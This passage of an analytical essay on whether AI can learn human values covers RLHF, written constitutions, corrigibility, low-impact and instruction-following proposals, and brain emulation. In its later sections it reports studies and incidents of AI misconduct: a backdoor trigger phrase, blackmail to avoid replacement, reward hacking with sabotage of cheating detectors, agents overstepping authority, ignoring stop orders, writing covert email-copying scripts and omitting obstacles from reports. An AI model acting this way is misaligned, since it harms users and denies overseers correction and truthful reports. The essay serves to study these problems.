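The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The program that started from nothing had no basis for choosing the true rewards over any others that fitted. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 percent for the program that started from an optimal planner. Judging the programs only by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

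Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two methods that worked. A neural network only approximates planning, and they thought the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the agents' biases. When an exact planner replaced the network, the program recovered 98 percent of the reward for the optimal agent. But it recovered less than 9 percent for two of the noisy agents and averaged 72 percent over all twelve, so the full results are more favorable to learning than the optimal agent's result suggests.

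Both successful methods also needed something that behaviour could not provide. One assumed that the agent was close to optimal, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. This is plausible for someone finding their way through a maze, but less so for someone who has put off making a will for years. The other needed thousands of cases in which the experimenters already knew what the agent wanted. Researchers can collect such cases for chess players, who nearly always want to win, and learn from them how people overlook good moves. It would be much harder to find cases where researchers know how much a person wanted to make a will. They also could not assume that Nadia plans her evenings the way she plays chess, because people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

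## Do language models that understand human values remove the problem?

Nadia's friends can make sense of her because they share assumptions about what people tend to want. Those assumptions appear throughout human writing, including novels and advice columns, and developers train language models on more of that writing than anyone could read. An AI might therefore learn assumptions from text that it could never work out from watching Nadia's evenings.

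The first reader to comment on Taylor's essay thought language models already represent human values well, and argued that training therefore only has to give some of a model's existing concepts priority over the rest, rather than supply a morality from scratch. The reader agreed that these values would be hard to write as a mathematical function, but said the same of "maximise paperclips". In the reader's view, an advanced AI would build its goals from its own learned concepts, and could then hold any goal that people can express in language. If it pushed a goal too far, the reader suggested, developers could treat this as a kind of overfitting and make the AI act cautiously wherever it was unsure what was good.

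If this is right, nobody has to search an AI's model for the concept of honesty, because the AI already links the word "honesty" to that concept. Taylor largely accepted this for current language models and told another commenter that methods like Christiano's would basically work on them. Her argument concerns later AIs that replace human concepts with more effective ones.

### The argument over GPT-4

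In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He was addressing the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form people can consult. He didn't claim the researchers had expected AI to misunderstand people. An AI that merely understands human values may not provide such a function, since it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, does answer moral questions, and Barnett thought its judgements came close to an average person's. He expected its successors to be good enough soon to serve as the function, but left open how to make an AI care about maximising it.

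Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because something complicated has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a dependable way of putting anything there. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building it.

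However, a short description can refer to something complicated. One participant summed up Barnett's case as a piece of code that calls GPT and asks what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. If an AI only has to care about the output of that code, the complexity of human values hardly matters. A sceptic replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, yet nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning. That is a fair point about how useful the answers would be, but it doesn't explain how to make the AI act on them.

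As an AI's world model improves, another participant pointed out, everything in it becomes easier to specify, including wrong goals, so what matters is how the intended goal compares with others that would do equally well in training. Suppose training favours simpler goals, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. Before the AI knows much about people, "do what is good for them" takes 1,000 bits and "do what they will approve of" takes 995. Once it has a rich model of people, these fall to 40 and 35, but training still favours approval by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the gap could just as easily narrow or reverse as the AI learns more about people.

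Nate Soares of MIRI objected to Barnett's standard. A model may know that you should call an ambulance if a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but that doesn't show it can identify something that would still be worth having after a superintelligence had optimised for it. Soares didn't think people could do this directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly by specifying a process for finding the answer, as coherent extrapolated volition does. If that process were run on a model's imitation of people instead of on people, small errors in imitating how humans reflect could greatly change the result.

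Barnett asked what people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with something like extrapolated volition by itself. He admitted this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

### What had MIRI's researchers claimed?

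MIRI researchers' older writings support each side on a different point. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) stated that a machine smart enough to work out its makers' intentions need not act on them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares published this eight years before GPT-4, so MIRI's researchers didn't invent the distinction between knowing and caring to explain away later results.

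But Soares also argued in the same paper that if value is fragile, specifying it correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible". In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, he said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's search for plans to whatever that process produced. Barnett is therefore right that MIRI treated choosing the target as a hard problem in itself. During the debate, Soares put it at less than a fifth of the whole problem, a smaller share than the earlier texts suggest.

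Barnett also points to a passage in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* where Yudkowsky refers to all the judgements "you would make". This can fairly be read as an ordinary person's standard, which a model would meet if it reproduced an ordinary person's judgements. But Yudkowsky goes on to imagine genies intelligent enough to do things that neither he nor his readers would think of, and people have no ready-made judgements about those.

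The 2017 talk included a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. Barnett replies that language models usually do what people mean, and that he doesn't expect them to fail dramatically at such tasks. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the example, says it illustrated a gap in theory, since nobody could formally describe an optimiser that would predictably fill a cauldron and then stop, without serious side effects. He says MIRI never meant to predict how machine learning systems would handle such a task. That may well be how the researchers saw it, but listeners could easily have taken "pretty realistic" as a prediction.

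Much of the disagreement comes from the order in which AI abilities developed. Bensinger had argued in 2013 that designers can't ask a superintelligence how to write the program that will grow into it, because they need the program first. But GPT-4 had a good grasp of human values while it was far too weak to take over anything, and people could still question it and use its answers. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so early. This should be good news on any view, because it gives developers something much better than a handwritten list of values to use in training more capable systems.

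GPT-4 still falls short of the function MIRI wanted, though. Barnett quotes an Arbital page that describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 takes a description in words, so someone has already put the situation into human terms. Any current model can say that stealing a diamond wrongs its owner. But before it can judge a plan for guarding the vault, someone has to solve the ontology identification problem, which here means translating the predictor's internal numbers into the sentence "a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake". The gap may be small for an AI that thinks mostly in language, but it would be much larger for one that predicts events with concepts no sentence expresses.

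### Teaching with comparisons

Developers commonly convey values to a language model through human feedback. They show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that fits those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

This is the noisy rationality formula for two options. Finally, they adjust the language model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

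The initial training on text gives the model a representation of human values, among many other things. The comparisons are meant to pick out that representation by example, and the last stage trains the model to act on whatever the examples picked out. If 60 percent of people choose a flattering reply over a blunt and more accurate one, the reward model will score the flattering reply about 0.4 higher. Training then pushes the language model to flatter everybody, including the 40 percent who would rather have the truth.

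This is a practical form of Taylor's worry that trainers can check what people say but not what they want. She thought that learning what people want would require something closer to inferring their goals from how they plan, which leads back to the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its written guidelines for the model already prohibited flattery. Users had rated responses by what they liked in the moment, but many of them did not want the assistant that resulted.

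Human feedback can also teach a model to seem right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The human simulator in the vault would also lead people to accept wrong answers, although these models may have learned only a persuasive style.

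### Teaching with principles

Developers can use written principles to refer to a value by name. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. In this long document, the company mostly explains its reasons and asks the models to use good judgement, but it also lists a few things they must never do. Anthropic uses "good" and "ethical" without defining them, and says it means whatever those words ordinarily mean. Claude models then help turn the document into training material, for example by writing conversations where it applies and ranking possible replies by how well they follow it.

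OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, including an order of authority among the company, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. OpenAI has also trained some models to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before they answer.

Both companies are doing what Taylor's first critic recommended. They use a word to select a concept that the model already has, then train the model to give that concept priority. The method relies heavily on the model's understanding of English, which is now fairly reliable. Principles don't change the last stage much, because training must still connect the concept to behaviour, and developers can mostly check only the behaviour.

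Spizzirri argues that a model trained this way learns which replies count as compliant but not what the principles mean. He offers no experiment to support this, and a model that can apply a principle to new cases has presumably learned something of its meaning. He argues more persuasively that "Be helpful and harmless" gives no way to resolve conflicts between the two goals, so the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the text.

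In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one legitimate value against another, such as a business's profits against fairness, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Some differences reflect what each company wanted, but the researchers traced many to contradictions and gaps in the companies' written principles.

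Spizzirri also expects AI to change what the words mean. Suppose developers train a model to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. A more capable model may learn to give clear explanations that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could then mean clear or true, just as the third square in de Blanc's corridor could correspond to several places once the corridor grew. People have always known that a plausible excuse can be false, and a model that learns ordinary English will learn this too, so Spizzirri seems wrong to think that the distinction did not exist when the developers chose the word. He also raises the harder problem that people who rate explanations can't tell whether a clear one is true.

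### Testing what models know

Evidence about whether models understand human values comes mainly from asking them for moral judgements. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This is strong evidence that a model can produce moral reasoning people respect. However, the ratings measure approval, and a model trained on human approval ought to score well on them.

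In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models they tested also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded the question. For example, such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether Maria should keep a promise and when asked whether she should break it. The researchers' last study suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If so, feedback gives the right concepts priority but also adds distortions.

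A person who gets inconsistent advice can ask again, but an AI searching for the highest-scoring plan has no reason to. If the score depends on wording, the AI can raise a plan's score by describing the plan differently. Barnett's proposed function would have to score plans much more consistently before anyone connected it to a powerful optimiser, even if its average judgement were as good as a person's.

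### Do models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have anything like a utility function. They gave models pairs of outcomes described in words, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and made them say which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best explained the choices. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

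P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

These utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models also preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 percent of the time. By the test suggested earlier for people, that a utility function should be compact and predict new choices, this is some evidence that the models' preferences have real structure. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life at about ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. No developer had asked for either preference. If the findings hold, a model can give excellent answers about the equal worth of human lives and still have preferences that contradict them.

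*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave reasons for doubt. Models' apparent cultural values shifted with trivial changes to a question's layout, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. The paper also re-examined the comparison of lives and found that the apparent favouritism depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. The model generally treated the lives as equal when given that option.

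Forced choices may still reveal a leaning that polite answers hide, as they sometimes do in people. But both studies rely on asking models to compare short descriptions. The answers are weak evidence about motivation, because a model that expresses a preference in a survey may not act on it during a task.

### Do trained values hold in unfamiliar situations?

Better evidence about motivation comes from changing a model's training or circumstances and watching what it does. In work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or anti-human answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. When the user in the examples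 asked for insecure code for a class on security, training on the same code had no such effect.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave malicious answers when the phrase was there and otherwise seemed normal. A network can therefore have whatever understanding produces decent answers and still not use it. The result also gives optimists some support, because training on insecure code affected the model's behaviour so widely only because the model already had a general notion of bad behaviour. A model with a general notion of good behaviour might learn to act on it just as readily.

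In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then attempted it anyway. If that reasoning reflects what drove the choice, this is direct evidence that a model can understand a human value without adopting it as a goal.

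The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and reported no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it said the situation was real, and 7 percent when it said it was a test. So the models were not simply acting out a story they recognised as fiction. The difference also means that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

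Another Anthropic experiment in 2025, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, followed a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. As it did so, it also began to feign good values and, in 12 percent of trials, to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Training on human feedback from conversations then restored good behaviour in ordinary conversation, but some of the misbehaviour survived when the model worked as an agent. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned what to say in conversation more thoroughly than what to care about.

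Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks mostly stopped it from misbehaving elsewhere, though it went on cheating. How the model understood its behaviour affected what it learned from being rewarded for it, so understanding and motivation are not as separate in language models as Yudkowsky's ball-bearing example implies. Developers can use a model's understanding to shape its motivation, though so far they have learned how to do this mainly by trial and error.

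An AI might also behave well without caring about things as people do. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on. An AI with strange motives might be similarly dependable. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep an AI smarter than people from seeking power over them, and he would want to end that reliance as soon as possible.

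## Could an AI be safe without a full account of human values?

Designers might not need to give an AI human values. They could build one that follows instructions and checks when it is unsure, accepts correction and shutdown, avoids side effects, or pursues only its next short task. People would still decide what matters, and the designers would have much less to specify.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment under Taylor's post that developers are very unlikely to tell the first powerful AI to make humanity flourish. He expects them to want it to do what they mean, which would postpone the hard questions about what people value and whose values win when they conflict. A later review of the post agreed and added that the makers of such an AI could correct their mistakes instead of having to get everything right the first time. Taylor had partly anticipated this objection.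 She accepts that an AI could act compatibly with human values without sharing them, but she expects the alternatives to be hard to specify and to make the AI less effective.

### Doing what somebody means

Herd sets out the idea in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), where DWIM stands for "do what I mean". The AI works out what an instruction probably means, and asks before acting if it finds conflicting interpretations or expects consequences above a threshold its user has set. Herd finds inverse reinforcement learning clumsy by comparison, since an AI that is unsure what someone wants can ask. He also expects a smarter AI to be better at noticing when it is unsure.

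The AI's makers still have to specify whose instructions count and when the AI should ask. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of misreading an instruction, the mistake would cost the user *L*, and an interruption costs *c*. It should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 1 percent and an interruption costs £2, the AI should go ahead with a £50 purchase, where the expected loss is £0.50, and ask before signing a £10,000 contract, where it is £100. It would still ask if it underestimated the loss from the contract tenfold. The AI therefore needs only a rough idea of what people care about, and errors in that idea matter much less than errors in a goal that it maximises. But an AI that gives something no weight will never ask about it, however much is at stake.

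Checking with a person takes time. That hardly matters to someone booking a holiday, but an AI running a factory overnight would have either to stop and wait for an answer or to guess. Companies that let their AIs guess more often will get more work out of them.

The proposal also leaves open whose meaning the AI should follow. Herd would like a powerful AI to serve all of humanity, but he acknowledges that one built this way might serve a single person or a board of directors. The proposal also doesn't explain how to make an AI adopt the goal. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) claims that the approach would reduce some central difficulties of alignment without fully solving them. By *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd was less confident that the approach would be easy and more confident that developers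 would try it.

One reader of that essay asked whether people could tell such an AI to act on its own and do the right thing. If they did, the AI would immediately need the account of human values that its makers had put off. The makers can put it off only while people keep giving the AI narrower instructions.

### Accepting correction

An AI may follow instructions well and still resist the instruction to stop. For example, an AI that runs a paperclip factory and wants only to make paperclips might expect to make 100 tonnes this year if nobody interferes, and 10 tonnes if somebody presses its stop button in February. Disabling the button would reduce its output by one tonne. If the AI expects someone to press the button, it can make more paperclips by disabling the button first, 99 tonnes rather than 10.

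The designers could give the AI extra credit when somebody stops it. With 90 tonnes of credit it would score 100 either way, so it would only lose a tonne by disabling the button. With 95 it would score 105 if stopped, so it would have a reason to provoke people into pressing the button. With 80 it would go back to disabling the button. Only a credit between 89 and 90 tonnes avoids both problems.

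*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) proposes a way to set the credit automatically. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block a change to its goal without losing anything by doing so, and receives that amount when it accepts the change. The paper claims that this produces a corrigible version of nearly any goal without reducing performance, which would answer one of Taylor's two doubts. Designers would still have to get a neural network to adopt the goal, and the AI would have to recognise the official channels through which people request changes. An AI that does equally well whether it accepts or blocks a change also has no reason to repair a broken stop button.

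MIRI researcher Max Harms would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that combining it with another goal, such as curing cancer, is fragile, because the other goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It would protect itself only to help those people stay in control, and work on a cure for cancer only because they had asked it to.

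This goal is shorter than a list of human values, but its terms are difficult to define. Taylor describes a corrigible AI as one that wants to be shut off whenever people would want that if it had not manipulated them, so designers have to say what counts as manipulation. An operator needs to hear that stopping the factory will spoil a batch of steel, but an AI could word the warning to make the operator too anxious to stop the factory. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* says the AI should aim to do something like what a fully informed version of the user would want. That brings back the problem of Fred and the two boxes, because somebody has to decide how to idealise the user. An AI that followed only the user's actual corrections would avoid this problem, but it would also carry out orders the user later regretted.

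Supporters hope that even a roughly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. Sceptics reply that an AI keeps changing as it learns, and that some changes might weaken its tendency to seek correction or its ability to notice the changes. Nobody has shown that the AI's help in fixing flaws would outweigh these effects.

### Making paperclips without wrecking the neighbourhood

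Taylor uses a paperclip factory to explain what low impact would cost. An AI that avoided disturbing the environment would pass up some ways of extracting resources that would yield more paperclips. In the simplest version, designers subtract a penalty from the AI's score, equal to its impact on the world multiplied by some weight. With invented numbers, the AI might face these choices:

| Plan | Paperclips (tonnes) | Impact | Score, weight 0.2 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 8 |
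|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry a hillside | 100 | 60 | 88 | 40 | −380 |
| Recycle scrap | 70 | 10 | 68 | 60 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI quarries the hillside if the weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. Any weight between 0.6 and 7 makes it recycle scrap, so the designers don't need to set it precisely. But their factory produces 30 percent less than one that quarries, and Taylor worries that safer AIs would lose business to less careful ones. She notes that well-functioning economies already discourage illegal and visibly harmful side effects, which would narrow the gap.

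The impact column is much harder to fill in. If impact means the weight of material moved, quarrying a hill that nobody visits counts for more than tipping a canister of poison into a reservoir. A measure that ranks them sensibly has to include some of what people care about. Designers also have to choose what to compare the world with. If the AI compares it with a world in which the factory never opened, the prosperity that the factory's wages bring to the town counts as impact, and the AI has a reason to undo it.

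Small physical changes can matter a great deal to somebody. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent reported that it had already done so, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place. It could not undo the cancellation. Nobody had forbidden the agent to cancel other people's bookings, so it seems to have failed to understand an unstated limit rather than disregarded a stated one. A penalty on physical impact would have been very small in this case.

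### Working on short tasks

An AI that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a plan that would give it power next year. This is one reason Taylor worried little about language models in 2023. But such an AI also won't plan for the long term. Suppose oiling a machine loses two tonnes of paperclips today but prevents a breakdown that would lose 20 next month. An AI that counts only today's output won't oil the machine. Its manager can make oiling one of today's tasks, but then the manager has done the planning. Taylor points out that people would have to do at least some of the work of dividing a long project into short ones, and somebody must also specify how to judge each part.

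A short-term goal doesn't limit how far an AI will go while pursuing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. OpenAI's explanation covers what the agents were trying to do, but not whether they recognised that they had gone too far.

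### Finding "the programmers" and "shut down"

All of these proposals use words that refer to things in the world, so an AI with different concepts would have to find those things in its own model. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser could lose track of its programmers when its model of physics changed. A more ordinary AI might never form a concept of them. It might instead predict changes to its code by tracking a stream of messages, which would match the programmers' wishes until somebody else started sending them.

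| Instruction | A clear case | A case that divides the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the programmers | The people who built the AI type a command | A programmer's account sends a command written by another AI |
| Allow people to shut you down | Somebody turns off the only computer running the AI | That computer goes off, but programs the AI started elsewhere keep working |
| Avoid side effects | The factory poisons a river | Its cheap paperclips put a competitor out of business |

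This smaller translation is probably easier because it covers a few concepts instead of everything people care about, and trainers can check many of the results. They can see whether an AI asked before deleting a file, or whether a program is still running, but they can't see what somebody values. They can also test a stop button thousands of times in different circumstances. The AI can ask when it recognises that a case is unclear.

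The doubts are about cases that tests don't cover. A capable AI that would benefit from a narrow reading of "shut down" has a reason to look for one, and an AI that has already misidentified its programmers will direct its questions to the wrong target. Yudkowsky also suspects that other minds would not naturally form the concept of corrigibility. The smaller translation is probably enough for limited tasks under close supervision, but that is much less certain for an AI that people can no longer supervise closely.

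### Do AI systems stay within their instructions?

By 2026 developers were giving AI agents email accounts, web browsers and long tasks, so there is now evidence about how well they respect limits stated in plain words. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. ITWeb reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents of deployed systems acting against users' intentions or hiding what they had done. People tend to share surprising conversations, so these figures don't show how often such incidents happen. But monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

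These counts don't distinguish an AI that misunderstood a limit from one that disregarded it. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber favours the first explanation. He told ITPro, in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, that an agent doesn't reliably grasp boundaries that a human employee would take for granted. The gym booking fits his description, but some other cases do not.

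In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails she might delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything. It began deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop. According to SmarterArticles, the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait while condensing a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. Losing the instruction would be neither misunderstanding nor disregard, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her order to stop. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction to wait and had violated it. This doesn't establish disregard, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any record of why it acted.

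Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute give clearer evidence of disregard. The model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope, then went ahead because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those runs the model had understood the limit. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

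According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a federal form after being told not to. An explicit prohibition leaves little room for misunderstanding, though the agents could have lost the instruction, as Yue's agent seems to have. The agents also sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip. Cross doesn't mention an instruction against that, so the tip is hard to classify.

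OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It could have failed to ask because it misjudged what the user had allowed. Its inaccurate reports are harder to explain that way, because describing its own actions didn't require a subtle understanding of the user's wishes. The public accounts don't establish whether it knew that its reports were false.

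The case also shows how obedience can conflict with persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to work around a slow website but stop when it lacks a permission, and training that rewards finished work encourages it to push past both.

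OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of Herd's argument. OpenAI didn't need a theory of human values to see what was wrong, and it could hold the model back and try again. But Herd's proposal relies on the AI to check with people, and this model did that less reliably as it became more capable. For current systems, making the AI act on a limit seems harder than defining one.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it had also built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These measures limit what a model can do whether or not it obeys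 instructions.

The day after the release, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but is not certain. Neither misunderstanding nor disregard therefore clearly explains the agent's behaviour.

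In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they had met. The company is investigating why. Such omissions weaken the main advantage claimed for instruction following, because people can't correct mistakes they don't know about.

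## Would an emulated human brain avoid the problem?

A faithful computer model of Alice's brain, known as a whole brain emulation, would care about friends, pain and fairness because she does, and would think about them using her concepts. People could build it without knowing what she values, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read.

If we apply Taylor's example of food in Alice's stomach to an emulation of Alice, the emulation will take "me" to mean itself. It will look after itself, and the original Alice may still go hungry. Taylor points out that an emulation may matter morally in its own right, in which case at least somebody with human values is getting what they want. Everyone else would have to rely on the emulation's concern for other people.

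Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and he thinks some people and their emulations could come close to sharing all their aims. His evidence is mainly his own sense of how he would behave, which is weak support for a claim about people in general. He also expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift away from the original unless it keeps studying that person. Some desires would transfer badly. For example, Wyeth wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, so having a copy solve them might not satisfy him.

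Taylor adds that among minds close to the human design, capability and human values tend to go together. Evolution favoured these values because they helped people survive, and losing one usually makes a person less capable, as when people with pain asymbolia lose their aversion to pain. Very different minds could be more capable without sharing any human values, but small improvements to a human mind should be safer. The argument is plausible for people, who have bodies to protect, but an emulation in a data centre might lose its aversion to pain, and perhaps its sympathy, without getting worse at mathematics.

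She hopes that people would have to preserve their values only until enhanced humans were clever enough to take over the job. Yudkowsky expects even a misaligned AI to work out how to keep its own goals stable as it improves. Enhanced humans could do the same for human goals.

### Does it have to be an exact copy?

Taylor thinks high-fidelity emulation requires far more technology than seems necessary for the purpose. Neuroscientists might instead learn enough about how the brain represents and pursues its goals to build simulated humans with similar values and much greater ability. She thinks simpler human-like agents are even more likely to matter economically. They might follow certain laws or principles more consistently than people do, because they wouldn't have mental disorders or accidental defects in brain development.

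She acknowledges that removing supposed defects could also remove something people value. Simplifying a brain copy loses much of the appeal of copying, because whoever leaves out part of the brain has to know that the person's values don't depend on it.

The same choice came up in May 2024, when the Foresight Institute, which funds emulation research, brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss using emulation to align AI. Some approaches aimed for a high-fidelity digital brain. Others drew on existing work on brain maps, evolution and AI, and their supporters expected them to be faster and cheaper.

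Wyeth would try to produce a copy by training a new neural network to predict a person's actions from recordings of their brain. At first the recordings would be nearly up to date, which makes prediction easy. The network would then get increasingly old recordings, so it would have to reproduce more of the person's thinking itself.

Wyeth uses the recordings to answer Yudkowsky's warning that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person. A copy of Alice only has to think as she does and say one sentence, but a predictor has to judge how likely each possible sentence was, which could mean running the copy many times. Training might therefore produce something cleverer than Alice that predicts her well but isn't like her. Wyeth thinks this becomes less likely as prediction gets easier, and that the remaining difficulty is an ordinary machine learning problem.

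That may be optimistic. In the online discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher David Dalrymple thought that training a network to predict brain activity would be slightly better than training one to imitate someone's words, but still likely to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. With a scan of the brain's physical structure, researchers could work out what the brain would do from its mechanism instead of extrapolating from its past behaviour.

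Wyeth also suspects that nobody can reliably align a smarter agent with a typical person unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. He argues that an AI that learned someone's preferences across enough tasks would end up modelling them completely. He cites friendship as support, since close friends have detailed models of each other. But Fred's friend could hand him the right box without simulating his whole brain. Wyeth knows of no mathematical proof either way.

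People have proposed using emulations as researchers, as the starting point for a superintelligence, and as a reference for what humans value. These uses require different things of an emulation.

### Running trusted people as researchers

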